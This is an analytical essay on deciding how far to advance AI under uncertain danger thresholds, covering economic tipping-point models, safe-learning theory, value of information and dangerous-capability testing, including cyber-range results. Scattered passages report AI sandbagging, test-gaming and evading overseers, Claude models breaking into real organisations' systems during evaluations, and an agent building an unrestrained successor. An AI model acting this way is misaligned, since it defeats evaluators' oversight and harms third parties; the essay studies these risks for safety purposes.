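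Suppose that in the running example, a catastrophe at level x ends all payoffs and causes an extra loss of 10x. The developer has just jumped to 0.5, so the legacy is 37.5 percent. Keeping its systems in use earns 0.5 a year. But at first, the extra loss of 5 has about a 19 percent chance (0.375 × 0.5) of occurring each year, which makes the expected loss 0.94 a year. Because this exceeds the earnings, the developer should withdraw the systems.

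After about 21 months without a catastrophe, the legacy has fallen to 20 percent and the expected loss to 0.5 a year. The developer should then return to 0.5 and stay there, since this carries no new risk of crossing the threshold. Ignoring discounting, the retreat reduces expected payoff by 0.77 and expected losses by 1.09. If the legacy had started at 90 percent, the retreat would have lasted about seven years.

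If a catastrophe is certain to come, keeping one unit of capability in use yields one unit of payoff a year for an average of 1/D years, which is two years in this example. The developer should retreat if keeping that unit in use would add more than two units to the eventual loss, and otherwise carry on.

In Liski and Salanié's pandemic model, a planner who gives more weight to deaths begins with a complete lockdown, even if the legacy is small. Infections start at 230, close to the level the planner would choose if collapse were impossible. In simulations with initial legacies of 10, 50 and 90 percent, a larger legacy means a longer lockdown and a slower reopening, but infections always return to 230 eventually unless the health system collapses.

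Liski and Salanié suggest that different beliefs about the legacy could explain why Sweden had lighter Covid-19 restrictions than Finland and Norway. Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, argued that strict lockdowns would only postpone the inevitable. The example is awkward, though, because a large legacy encourages leniency only under the first theorem, while the similar long-run outcomes they also want to explain fit the second.

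### Three effects on a planner who cannot turn back

Guillouet and Martimort study a planner with fewer options, who cannot retreat because pollution only accumulates. Crossing the tipping point raises a catastrophe's arrival rate from zero to D, and nothing the planner does afterwards can change that rate. They identify three effects on how much the planner should pollute.

The irreversibility effect favours restraint because, as long as the tipping point may lie ahead, each unit of pollution brings it permanently closer. This would be true even if the planner knew exactly where it was.

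The pseudo-learning effect also favours restraint. Survival makes it more likely that the tipping point is still ahead, so the planner has more to protect. The learning is "pseudo" because the planner never finds out whether it has crossed the tipping point. If crossings were visible, polluting more would raise the chance of discovering the tipping point, which Guillouet and Martimort call genuine learning.

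The end-of-support effect works in the other direction. Near the highest level at which the tipping point could lie, the planner has almost certainly passed it already. Restraint then brings little benefit, so the planner lets pollution rise toward the level that would be best if the future did not matter.

In their numerical example, the tipping point is either at zero, and so already passed at the start, with a probability of 90 percent, or at 10. D is 1 per period and the discount rate is 1 percent. A planner who ignored the future would pollute at a rate of 2. One who knew that the tipping point was at 10 would start at 0.59, but the uncertain planner starts at 1.85. After about five periods without a catastrophe, the legacy has fallen to around 6 percent. From then until reaching 10, the uncertain planner pollutes less than the informed one would have at the same date. The best policy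 is nearly reckless at first and becomes careful because no catastrophe has occurred.

The end-of-support effect is tiny in that example, but it can be large when the tipping point could lie anywhere within a range. With the same discount rate and D, a planner who would notice a crossing should cut pollution to about 10 percent of the short-sighted rate just before the end of the range, while one who would not notice should still pollute at almost the full short-sighted rate.

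### Whether fatalism fits AI

Someone who believes AI development has already gone too far could use these results to argue for going faster. The argument depends on what a catastrophe destroys and on whether anyone can still influence it.

In *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts*, Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2010) separate these assumptions in a model of a fishery. The danger is either a total collapse of the fish stock or a lasting fall in its growth rate, and its probability is either fixed or higher when there are fewer fish.

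| | Fishing doesn't affect the risk | Fishing raises the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Total collapse | Fish more | Could go either way |
| Slower growth | No change | Fish less |

The case for fishing more is clear only when the loss would be total and nobody can influence the risk. The same conditions favoured pumping faster from the aquifer. If fishing raises the risk and the fishery would survive in a weaker state, the best policy is precautionary.

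De Zeeuw and Zemel (2012), in *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*, get similar results for pollution. If the event's only effect is to make each unit of pollution more harmful, the planner should emit less from the beginning. When the risk of the event depends strongly on the amount of pollution, the planner should emit less before the event than after it, because the planner may still be able to prevent the event.

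Human extinction is a total loss, which puts AI in the row where fatalism is possible. But fatalism also requires a very large legacy. Suppose the developer at 0.5 can either stay there or go straight to 1, which is certain to trigger a catastrophe if earlier advances haven't. With D at 0.5 and a discount rate of 2 percent, going to 1 is better only if the legacy is above 96 percent. If the catastrophe is slower, with an average delay of 20 years, this threshold drops to 60 percent. With the same delay but a discount rate of 0.1 percent, which someone who cares about future generations might use, it rises to 98 percent. The case for fatalism is therefore strongest when the catastrophe is slow and unstoppable and the person judging it gives most weight to the next few decades.

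A fixed rate of arrival is also doubtful for AI. Liski and Salanié assume, as do Guillouet and Martimort, that once something has triggered the catastrophe, further advances do not bring it closer. If AI systems are already working against human control, making them more capable would probably help them succeed sooner. A developer would then gain time by holding capability down, even if it was certain it had crossed the threshold.

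A catastrophe may still be preventable after it has been triggered. In Liski and Salanié's model, the skater can reduce the damage but cannot stop the ice from breaking. A developer that has released a dangerous AI system, however, may still be able to find it and shut it down before Kokotajlo's point of no return. During that time, a stronger suspicion that something has gone wrong is a reason to stop and search.

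Preparation can also reduce the harm if prevention fails. In De Zeeuw and Zemel's model, the planner can pay for protection such as dikes, which works only if it is in place before the event. Depending on the cost, the planner should build it at once, later or never. Having this option also means the planner should emit more, even before building anything. For AI, using the delay to harden computer networks against attack would reduce the damage from some failures, but a developer that counts on future defences may advance further before they exist.

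## Learning by trial when one trial can be fatal

People usually find out how well a new technology works by using it and correcting their mistakes. Computer scientists have proved that this kind of learning works very well under broad conditions, but nearly all their proofs assume the learner can recover from every mistake. A developer that might cross a danger threshold can't assume this. It needs a rule for deciding whether to try at all, and a way to learn about the danger without setting it off.

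### Bandits and regret

The standard model of trial and error is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A player faces several arms, each with an unknown average payoff, and chooses one each round. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) gives the example of doctors testing two medicines on a long series of patients. The doctors want to learn which medicine is better while giving the worse one to as few patients as possible.

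Regret measures how well a player handles this conflict. It is the expected total reward from playing the best arm in every round, minus the expected total from the player's actual choices. If one medicine cures 60 percent of patients and the other 50 percent, doctors who give the worse one to 100 out of 10,000 patients have a regret of 10 cures. With good bandit algorithms, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so regret per round shrinks toward zero.

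These algorithms try every arm at least a few times, which does little harm as long as a bad trial loses little and doesn't affect later rounds. Riou and colleagues study games in which the player starts with a budget and must stop for good when it runs out. Suppose the budget is 3, and the better arm wins 1 with a probability of 60 percent and otherwise loses 1. Even a player who always chooses that arm has a 29.6 percent chance of eventual ruin. Using just the first round to try an arm with even odds raises this to 32.1 percent. That one trial lowers the chance of surviving to collect all later winnings by 2.5 percentage points, so the expected loss from it grows in proportion to the length of the game.

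Riou and colleagues prove that for any policy the player adopts, there are some arms for which another policy would earn more, by an amount proportional to the number of rounds. The best a player can do is start with the safest arm, build up a reserve, and only then experiment.

A reserve does not help if a single loss can exceed it. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider an agent, a program that chooses actions. It can act by following a policy that works well in familiar situations, or abstain for a reward of zero. Acting gives a reward of at most 1, but can lose any amount in an unfamiliar situation. If extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts in the first round, without checking how familiar the situation is, can have infinite expected regret. This includes bandit algorithms that begin by trying every arm once.

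### When a risky arm is worth starting

A developer must decide how sure to be that a system is safe before using it. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) analyzes this decision for users of a new machine that may be unreliable. In the paper's simplest case, a good machine never breaks down, and a bad one breaks down at random at a known rate. The rule below is the paper's result for a single user, restated in terms of benefits.

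Suppose a new AI system brings a benefit of g a year. With probability p it is dangerous, in which case a catastrophe arrives at a constant rate of k a year and causes a loss of L. The developer discounts the future at rate r, sees no sign of danger before the catastrophe, and gets zero if it never starts the system.

A safe system is worth g/r. A dangerous one brings benefits only until the catastrophe, which makes them worth g/(r + k). The expected loss, discounted because it comes later, is kL/(r + k). The developer should therefore start only if

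(1 − p) × g/r + p × (g − kL)/(r + k) > 0

Solving for p gives the highest acceptable probability of danger:

p* = g(r + k) / [k(g + rL)]

With g = 1, r = 0.05, k = 0.1 and L = 1,000, a safe system is worth 20 and a dangerous one −660, so the cut-off probability of danger is about 2.9 percent. Starting has an expected value of 6.4 at a probability of 2 percent and −0.4 at 3 percent.

The first breakdown proves that the system is dangerous, and the developer then stops using it. A developer that ignored this option to quit would set the cut-off at 1 percent. It would compare a yearly benefit of 1 with an expected yearly loss of p × 0.1 × 1,000, as if it would keep running a dangerous system after each breakdown. The higher cut-off still applies if the breakdown is human extinction, even though nobody is left to stop using the system, because extinction can happen only once.

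| Loss from catastrophe (L) | Highest acceptable p | Highest acceptable p, ignoring the option to quit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 2.9% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003% | 0.001% |

The cut-off approaches zero as L grows. With these values of r and k, the option to quit raises the cut-off by at most a factor of three, so the option makes little practical difference when losses are very large.

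The effect of the discount rate depends on whether L changes with it. If L stays at 1,000 and r falls to 0.1 percent, the cut-off rises to about 50 percent, because the benefits of a safe system now also add up to 1,000. But if a developer gives the future more weight, a catastrophe that destroys the future should count for more too. L is 50 times the value of a safe system in the original example, and if that ratio stays the same, the cut-off for the more patient developer is just under 2 percent. Slow dangers are easier to accept for a developer who discounts heavily. At the original discount rate, a breakdown rate of 0.01 a year raises the cut-off to almost 12 percent, even though a dangerous system would still cause a catastrophe eventually.

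### Starting now or never

If p is above the cut-off, the developer should hold back. But then it learns nothing, because in this model the only evidence comes from running the system. p, and therefore the decision, will be the same next year.

If p is below the cut-off, the developer should start. Each year without a catastrophe then makes danger less likely, as it did when harm was delayed, so p falls further below the cut-off and the developer never has a reason to stop unless a catastrophe happens. Starting at 2.5 percent, for example, p falls to about 0.9 percent after ten years without one. Keller and Rady sum this up as no news being good news. A researcher hoping for a breakthrough is in the opposite position, because each year without one makes success look less likely, and at some point it makes sense to give up.

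Diekert's once-or-never result has the same form, but there the whole risk comes with the move itself, while here it is spread over many years. A reckless decision can therefore look good for a long time. A developer that starts at p = 20 percent, far above the cut-off, has an 87 percent chance of surviving the first ten years. If it does, p is still 8.4 percent, which is above the cut-off, so it should stop. p would fall to the cut-off only after about 21 quiet years, and from then on the developer should continue.

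Outside information can break the deadlock. If p is 5 percent and this information halves the odds of danger, p falls to 2.6 percent and the developer can start.

### Asking a mentor

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the outside information comes from a mentor. In each round, the agent sees a new situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the chance of surviving all rounds is the product of the payoffs. An agent with a 99.9 percent chance of surviving each round has a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds and a 0.005 percent chance of surviving 10,000.

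When payoffs multiply, an agent with low average regret can still be unlikely to survive. Suppose it makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, and each mistake has a 5 percent chance of causing catastrophe. Its average risk is 0.05 percent per round, but its chance of surviving all the rounds is 0.6 percent. Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret as the gap between the mentor's overall chance of survival and the agent's, and they want this gap to shrink to zero as the number of rounds grows. They also want the agent to become self-sufficient, so the share of rounds in which it asks for help should shrink to zero.

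The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe has happened, not how likely it was. To learn anything from the mentor's answers, the agent has to apply them to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that using advice from another situation adds a risk at most proportional to the distance between the two situations, which they call "local generalization".

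The paper's first theorem shows that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks its mentor a question shrinks to zero, then in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, and advice about one doesn't help with the others. Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them. With the paper's payoffs, each wrong choice carries an average risk of about 1 in 40,000. The agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than 1 in 50,000.

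The positive theorem requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. This rules out classes flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers. A simple class, such as all rules of the form "stop above a certain level", qualifies as long as an adversary does not pick the exact situations. The agent learns the mentor's policy with a standard algorithm. Before acting, it asks the mentor for help unless the mentor has already recommended the same action in a similar enough situation. Both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks then go to zero.

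Regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help both fall slowly when situations differ in many ways. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the formulas give a regret of 0.01 and have the agent asking for help in 10 percent of rounds if situations vary along one dimension. With ten dimensions, regret is about 0.5 and the agent asks in 72 percent of rounds. The theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but for anything as complicated as advanced AI, the agent would be asking for help nearly all the time.

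### Cautious agents in an irreversible world

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends these results to worlds where an action can permanently change what is possible later. Its "Heaven or Hell" problem illustrates the difficulty. One action leads to high rewards forever, another leads to low rewards forever, and nothing shows in advance which is which. Some earlier guarantees compare an agent with the best it could still do from its present position, so an agent already in Hell counts as a success. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who started where the agent did, so the regret of an agent in Hell keeps growing.

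Under assumptions similar to those of the earlier paper, Plaut and colleagues prove that both average regret and the share of questions go to zero. The agent therefore does nearly as well as its mentor at both obtaining rewards and staying safe. But it needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar each situation is, which nobody has, and they say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

An agent without a mentor can still be cautious. Liaw and Plaut give theirs a trusted region around familiar situations. The agent always abstains outside this region and acts within it unless the evidence shows that acting is harmful. The region's radius grows slowly with the planned number of rounds, doubling when that number rises from a thousand to a million. Average regret goes to zero as long as the situations keep coming from the same distribution.

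If every situation is very different from those the agent knows, however, no algorithm can guarantee this. The agent can act once and risk a ruinous loss, or abstain forever and perhaps miss a large benefit. Frontier AI development may be closer to this case than to the favourable one, because developers build each new model to do things that earlier models could not. Smaller advances would keep each model closer to what developers already know, but this helps only if the danger grows gradually.

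Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, build caution into the agent's expectations. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also believes that rewards as low as −M are possible. After a long run of high rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below. It also hands over control at random times, less and less often, to learn from the mentor. If it thinks a new situation has a probability q of bringing a reward of −M forever, its predicted value is at most 1 − (M + 1)q. With M at 1,000, it must hand over control once q reaches about 0.2 percent. As in the rule for breakdowns, the larger the possible loss, the smaller the probability of danger the agent will accept.

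Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this agent performs about as well as its best mentor, or better, almost all of the time. If M is large enough, the agent also never causes an event of a given kind before one of its mentors has done so. The required M doubles with each extra bit in the shortest computer program that can recognize the event, so the protection is strongest against catastrophes that are simple to describe.

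The agent avoids good novelties along with bad ones, so it can't achieve anything that requires abilities its mentors lack. For superintelligence, that would rule out many of the benefits that make the risk worth considering. The ideal version of the agent is also impossible to compute, and Ebtekar and Cohen warn that it might build a successor without the same restraints.

All of these cautious agents need something safe to fall back on, either the option to abstain or a mentor. Riou and colleagues show that an arm that never loses can eliminate the risk of ruin, provided the player starts with a large enough budget to find it. A developer that stops advancing has a safe arm only if its existing systems carry no state hazard.

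### Who could mentor a civilization?

A doctor can mentor a surgical robot because doctors already know how to operate, but nobody has taken a civilization safely past the point where AI becomes dangerous. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if it has no mentor who is almost always safe. A developer that wants to go ahead anyway has to find substitutes for a mentor, such as small-scale tests, weaker models and the record of past technologies, though none of these comes with a guarantee like the ones above.

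Small-scale tests are the closest substitute, because they examine the actual system before it can do much harm. But the results apply to full use only if the test resembles it. Some dangers might appear only when millions of copies of a system interact with each other and with the outside world. A scheming AI might also recognize the test and behave well until it is over. More tests of the same kind would then give false confidence, since they would all miss the same problem. Testing can also cause harm, as when Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations during evaluations of their hacking skills. Even a test that works is less informative than a mentor, because it can show that an action is dangerous without showing what to do instead.

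Weaker models have the advantage that people can survive their failures. Plaut and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that their theory leaves out learning from bad experiences that fall short of catastrophe, such as a case of food poisoning that makes someone more careful. Failures of weaker models could provide many lessons of this kind.

Those lessons carry over to stronger models only if local generalization holds, and it may fail at a danger threshold. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A spot of 3 millimetres and one of 3.1 millimetres usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, advice about the smaller spot would be dangerously wrong for the larger one. They reply that a better description of the spots would treat the two as very different. But to write such a description for AI, a developer would have to know where the risk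 jumps, or at least recognize the signs of a jump, which is what the developer is trying to learn.

Weaker models are therefore a better guide to dangers that grow steadily, as hacking skill might, than to dangers that begin suddenly. Loss of control could begin suddenly. When a weak model tries to evade its overseers, they catch it and the developer corrects it, but a slightly stronger model might succeed on its first attempt.

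Ebtekar and Cohen allow trusted AI systems to act as mentors, so an older, weaker model with a good record could take over from a newer one in unfamiliar situations. But the older model's record comes from situations it has already met, so it may know no better than the newer model what is safe in unfamiliar ones.

Past technologies provide experience from large-scale use. Keller and Rady describe how Airbus returned to nickel–cadmium batteries for its A350 after people suspected lithium-ion batteries of causing fires on Boeing's 787. Airbus could learn from another company's trial, the fires were limited, and an older battery was available. In a case like this, it can even be reasonable to continue after a failure. If good batteries also fail occasionally, one fire is evidence of a bad design but not proof.

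The record of past technologies is much less useful for judging the risk of extinction. Suppose people could list 100 technologies comparable to advanced AI, none of them fatal, and began with no idea what share of such technologies is fatal. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, puts the chance that the next one is fatal at 1 in 102, or about 1 percent. In the earlier example, that would be low enough if the loss is 1,000 but not if it is 10,000. For a loss of a million, the chance would be low enough only if the list contained about 33,000 technologies. Even a list that long would be weaker evidence than it seems, because only survivors can compile one, so it could never include a technology that killed everyone.

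## What early-warning tests are worth and how much warning they give

Small-scale tests are the nearest substitute AI developers have for guidance from experience, but they take staff, computing power and time that could go to other safety work. How much effort a test deserves depends on how much its result could improve a decision and whether the result arrives early enough to act on.

### The value of information

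Decision theorists measure a test's worth as the difference in expected payoff between someone who sees the result before choosing and someone with the same beliefs who has to choose now. They call this difference the value of information. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer defined it in 1961 as a gain in expected utility. Ronald Howard, in work from 1966 and 1967, treated it as the highest price a person should pay to see the result. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* advises against using the utility measure to compare information across different decisions when attitudes to risk matter. The running example counts only expected payoffs, so the two measures agree.

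In that example, the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.2 and 1. Without a test, the developer does best by moving from 0.2 to 0.5, which gives an expected payoff of 0.3125 per period.

A perfect test would reveal exactly where the threshold is, and the developer would then move to just below it and never cross. The developer's payoff would equal the threshold level, which averages 0.6, so the information is worth 0.2875 per period, the most that any test could be worth.

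Real tests give less complete information. Suppose a test shows only whether the threshold lies above 0.6. Half the time it does, and the developer can safely move to 0.6. Otherwise, the threshold lies between 0.2 and 0.6, and the best move is to 0.3, which the developer has a 75 percent chance of surviving, for an expected payoff of 0.225. The expected payoff with the test is the average of 0.6 and 0.225, or 0.4125.

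Suppose the same test misses danger one time in five. The alarm then sounds in 80 percent of the cases where the threshold lies below 0.6, or 40 percent of all cases. If the alarm stays silent, the developer should still move to 0.6, but moving there now carries a one-in-six chance of catastrophe and has an expected payoff of 0.5. The overall value is 0.4 × 0.225 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.39.

| What the developer learns | Expected payoff per period | Value of the information |
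|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3125 | 0 |
| The exact threshold | 0.6 | 0.2875 |
| Whether the threshold is above 0.6 | 0.4125 | 0.1 |
| The same, but missing one danger in five | 0.39 | 0.0775 |

A test's value also depends on the level it checks. A reliable test of whether the threshold is above 0.3 is worth only 0.025, because the developer would usually go past 0.3 anyway. A test of whether it is above 0.9 is worth 0.053, because the threshold is rarely that high. The best level to check is about 0.67, well beyond the point where the developer would stop without a test.

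### When a test is worth nothing

Suppose pressure from a rival commits the developer to 0.5 whatever the test shows. Even a reliable test then has no value, because it cannot change the decision. If the threshold lies above 0.6, the developer survives and gets 0.5. If it lies below 0.6, the developer has a 25 percent chance of surviving and an expected payoff of 0.125. The average is 0.3125, the same as without the test.

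An unreliable test can also leave the decision unchanged when a catastrophe is bad enough. Suppose the payoff in every period after a catastrophe is −L instead of zero, and the test misses one danger in five. Once L exceeds 2.2, which is 11 times the payoff at the safe level of 0.2, getting no warning from the test doesn't justify moving beyond that level. The developer stays at 0.2 whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing. If L is 100, the test would have to miss fewer than one danger in 250 before the absence of a warning justified even a small advance.

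False alarms do much less harm than misses. Suppose the test never misses danger but raises a false alarm in one safe case in five. When a catastrophe has a payoff of zero, this test is worth about as much as the one that misses danger. When a catastrophe is very harmful, it is still worth 0.16 per period, because the developer can rely on the absence of an alarm. People who design tests for severe dangers should therefore accept many false alarms to avoid a few misses.

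A test may be valuable to a reckless developer even if it is useless to a careful one. Suppose a developer at 0.2 will move to 0.5, regardless of the loss, unless an alarm sounds. The test that misses one danger in five reduces the developer's chance of catastrophe from 37.5 to 7.5 percent.

### How early a warning has to come

An alarm helps only if development can stop before the threshold. Suppose that capability rises at a steady pace and a test raises an alarm at some level short of the threshold. The distance between those two levels is the safety margin. In the worst case, development passes the alarm level just after a test. The developer finds out at the next test, then needs time to analyse the result and more time to stop. Capability keeps rising throughout, so the warning is sure to come in time only if

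safety margin > pace × (test interval + analysis time + response time)

Suppose a developer advances by 0.02 a month, tests every three months, and needs one month to analyse the results and two to stop. In the worst case, it stops six months after passing the alarm level, when it has advanced by another 0.12 and, if the safety margin is 0.1, has crossed the threshold.

Development is equally likely to pass the alarm level at any time between two tests, so the total delay is somewhere between three and six months. At 0.02 a month, the margin lasts five months, and the warning comes in time in two cases out of three. Changing only the pace changes how useful the test is:

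| Pace per month | Months before the margin runs out | Chance that the warning comes in time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 100% |
| 0.02 | 5 | 67% |
| 0.025 | 4 | 33% |
| 0.04 | 2.5 | 0% |

Slowing down gives protection by itself here, unlike when the threshold gave no warning, because the slower developer has advanced less when the test result arrives. Monthly tests would also be enough at 0.02 a month, since they would cut the longest delay to four months.

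Nobody knows the threshold, so nobody knows the margin either, but the developer can calculate the risk of stopping late. If it wants to stop at 0.4 but finds out and stops six months late, at 0.52, there is a 20 percent chance that it has crossed the threshold, given the uniform prior and a safe record up to 0.4. At half the pace, the chance is 10 percent.

The condition is harder to meet if AI speeds up its own development. If the pace doubles over those six months, the developer covers 0.17 instead of 0.12. Capability may also rise in jumps, in which case a single training run can raise it by more than the whole margin, and no testing schedule is fast enough. Tests can also miss dangers. If each test misses one danger in five and their errors are independent, two tests in a row miss only one in 25, but waiting for the second takes another three months, which lowers the highest safe pace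 from about 0.017 to 0.011 a month.

Results also go out of date. *Information Perishing and Replenishment*, a doctoral dissertation from Howard's research programme at Stanford, studies how information depreciates. For AI, a result can lose its value even if the model's name stays the same. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version completed it in 6 of 10 and also broke into a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten.

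### A model of dangerous-capability testing

Evaluators usually run many tests of different difficulty, not just the single alarm used in the examples so far. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model such a collection by placing danger on a single scale from 0 to 10 and ordering the tests by the level each can detect. The evaluators estimate danger as the highest level that any test detects.

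The estimate is a lower bound. In the model, a system never passes a test for a danger beyond its true level, but tests at or below that level may fail to detect what it can do. How often they succeed depends on test sensitivity, the rate of detection per unit of danger. If sensitivity is a constant k, then

chance that the estimate is too low by more than d = e^(−kd)

and the average shortfall is close to 1/k. With a sensitivity of 2, the estimate is about 0.5 too low on average, and with a sensitivity of 0.5 it is nearly 2 too low. Bova and colleagues call this error a positive bias, but by their own formula it is negative, because the estimate never exceeds the true danger.

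The main illustration sets the danger threshold at 5 and has danger rise by one unit per time step. It compares consistent testing with testing that becomes sparser above level 6, perhaps because evaluators ran out of money to design harder tests.

| Test sensitivity | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay when tests do detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 at every level | Almost zero | 0.5 steps |
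| 0.5 at every level | Just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
| 2, falling to 0.1 above level 6 | About 10% | Just under 0.5 steps |
| 0.5, falling to 0.1 above level 6 | About 40% | 1.27 steps |

The short delay in the last row is misleading because it excludes the 40 percent of cases in which nobody ever notices. If the threshold lies beyond the level where testing becomes sparse, the chance of missing it rises above 80 percent even with the better tests.

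Sparse testing at high danger levels also hides how fast danger is rising. With a sensitivity of 2 up to level 6 and 0.1 beyond it, the formula gives an average estimate of 5.5 for a system whose true danger is 6, and only 6.4 for one whose true danger is 10. Because the estimate rises by less than one unit while the true danger rises by four, evaluators could easily conclude that progress toward danger had slowed.

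Bova and colleagues use simulations to ask where a limited testing budget should go. If evaluators test only for dangers close to the current estimate, the estimate falls further behind, because each new set of tests starts from a figure that was already too low. If they test only around the threshold, they may see nothing for a long time, which leaves them with no trend to extrapolate and may lead funders to cut the budget. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between the two. They also find that starting late makes testing harder, because evaluators have less time to build the same tests and less idea of where to aim them.

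Competition can ruin even a well-designed programme. In another simulation by Bova and colleagues, developers fund good tests at first, then cut back as the rewards for speed grow. The early tests stay accurate long enough for everyone to trust them, but systems outgrow them near the threshold. Bova and colleagues add that people under a deadline may dismiss an early alarm as a mistake and spend their remaining effort justifying that decision. A short detection delay doesn't help then, just as it doesn't help the developer committed to 0.5.

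The model assumes that tests never give false alarms, although real ones do, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet estimate its test sensitivities from actual evaluations. It also measures only how capable a system is. Capability tests locate the frontier much better than the danger threshold, because somebody still has to decide which level of capability counts as dangerous. Passing a hacking test, for example, does not show whether that level of skill leads to catastrophe.

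### What recent hacking tests showed

Evaluators now have better tests for hacking than for any other danger. The UK government's AI Security Institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into without human help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on it. Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

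*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and that the institute's chief executive had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, but OpenAI launched the model before the institute published the results on 1 December, so anyone who relied on the public report got the warning after the release.

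A test that a model can only pass or fail tends to give this kind of sudden result. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the model must succeed at all of them. If it succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time, independently, it completes 3 percent of attacks. At 95 percent per step it completes 19 percent, and at 99 percent it completes 72 percent. Steady improvement at individual steps can therefore leave the score near zero for a long time before it rises sharply. Real models can retry a failed step, so these numbers are only illustrative, but a score of zero is weak evidence of how far a model is from succeeding.

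Graded scores give earlier warning. The AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 never finished the attack in The Last Ones but completed an average of 16 of its 32 steps, while Mythos Preview averaged 22. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports a similar pattern for the two generations of OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17 percent of hard problems and GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent, though neither solved any in the top difficulty grade. GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore already making some progress on difficult tasks, even though it scored zero on Zero Energy.

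Some of the warning did reach the people who needed it. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of its safety framework. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI then increased its testing of safeguards and security controls without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous. That is the right response when a test's negative result is hard to trust.

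The warning was also useful to defenders, because models that anyone can download usually reach a given skill some months after the leading models do. In 2025 that lag was 6 to 10 months in the AI Security Institute's hacking tests. It has narrowed since, and the institute cautions that its figures do not predict how soon downloadable models will match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. For a hospital or a bank, the lag has to cover the time needed to publish the result and repair the network.

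How much Zero Energy shows about real danger is less certain. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A success under those conditions may overstate what the model could do to a real company. So test results are not always lower bounds on danger, although they are in Bova and colleagues' model.

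### Why tests can understate danger

Testers do not always draw out everything a model can do, a problem known as under-elicitation. On The Last Ones, models completed more steps when the AI Security Institute let them read and write more text, and the scores were still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens (a token is a short piece of text). An attacker with a larger budget might have done better. Bova and colleagues describe the same problem in a case from 2024. The evaluation organisation METR expected its scores for an early OpenAI reasoning model to be too low because it had little time to build the software that helps a model carry out long tasks.

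A test can also become too easy to be informative. In July, Constantin (2026) described in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* how models were outrunning the benchmarks that measure their hacking ability. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100 percent on one of them, the public benchmark ExploitBench (Gooding, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*). The test cannot distinguish a model with that score from a much stronger one. GPT-6 Astra scored only 39 percent on a version rebuilt from security flaws of the previous three months (noze, *GPT-6 Astra*). That version can register further progress, but it will need rebuilding again as those security flaws become familiar.

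Developers need to test for more than the skills they meant to teach. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the AI Security Institute sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general progress in areas such as programming and autonomy. A model may therefore develop a dangerous skill that nobody trained it to have, at a level nobody has prepared a test for.

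The hardest case is a model that recognises a test and deliberately does badly. Bova and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, which found that some models deliberately underperformed when a high score on a dangerous skill would have worked against their goals. Running more tests then helps little, since two tests that find no danger may provide no more evidence than one. Evaluators have often looked for such behaviour in the reasoning that models write down, but that reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers.

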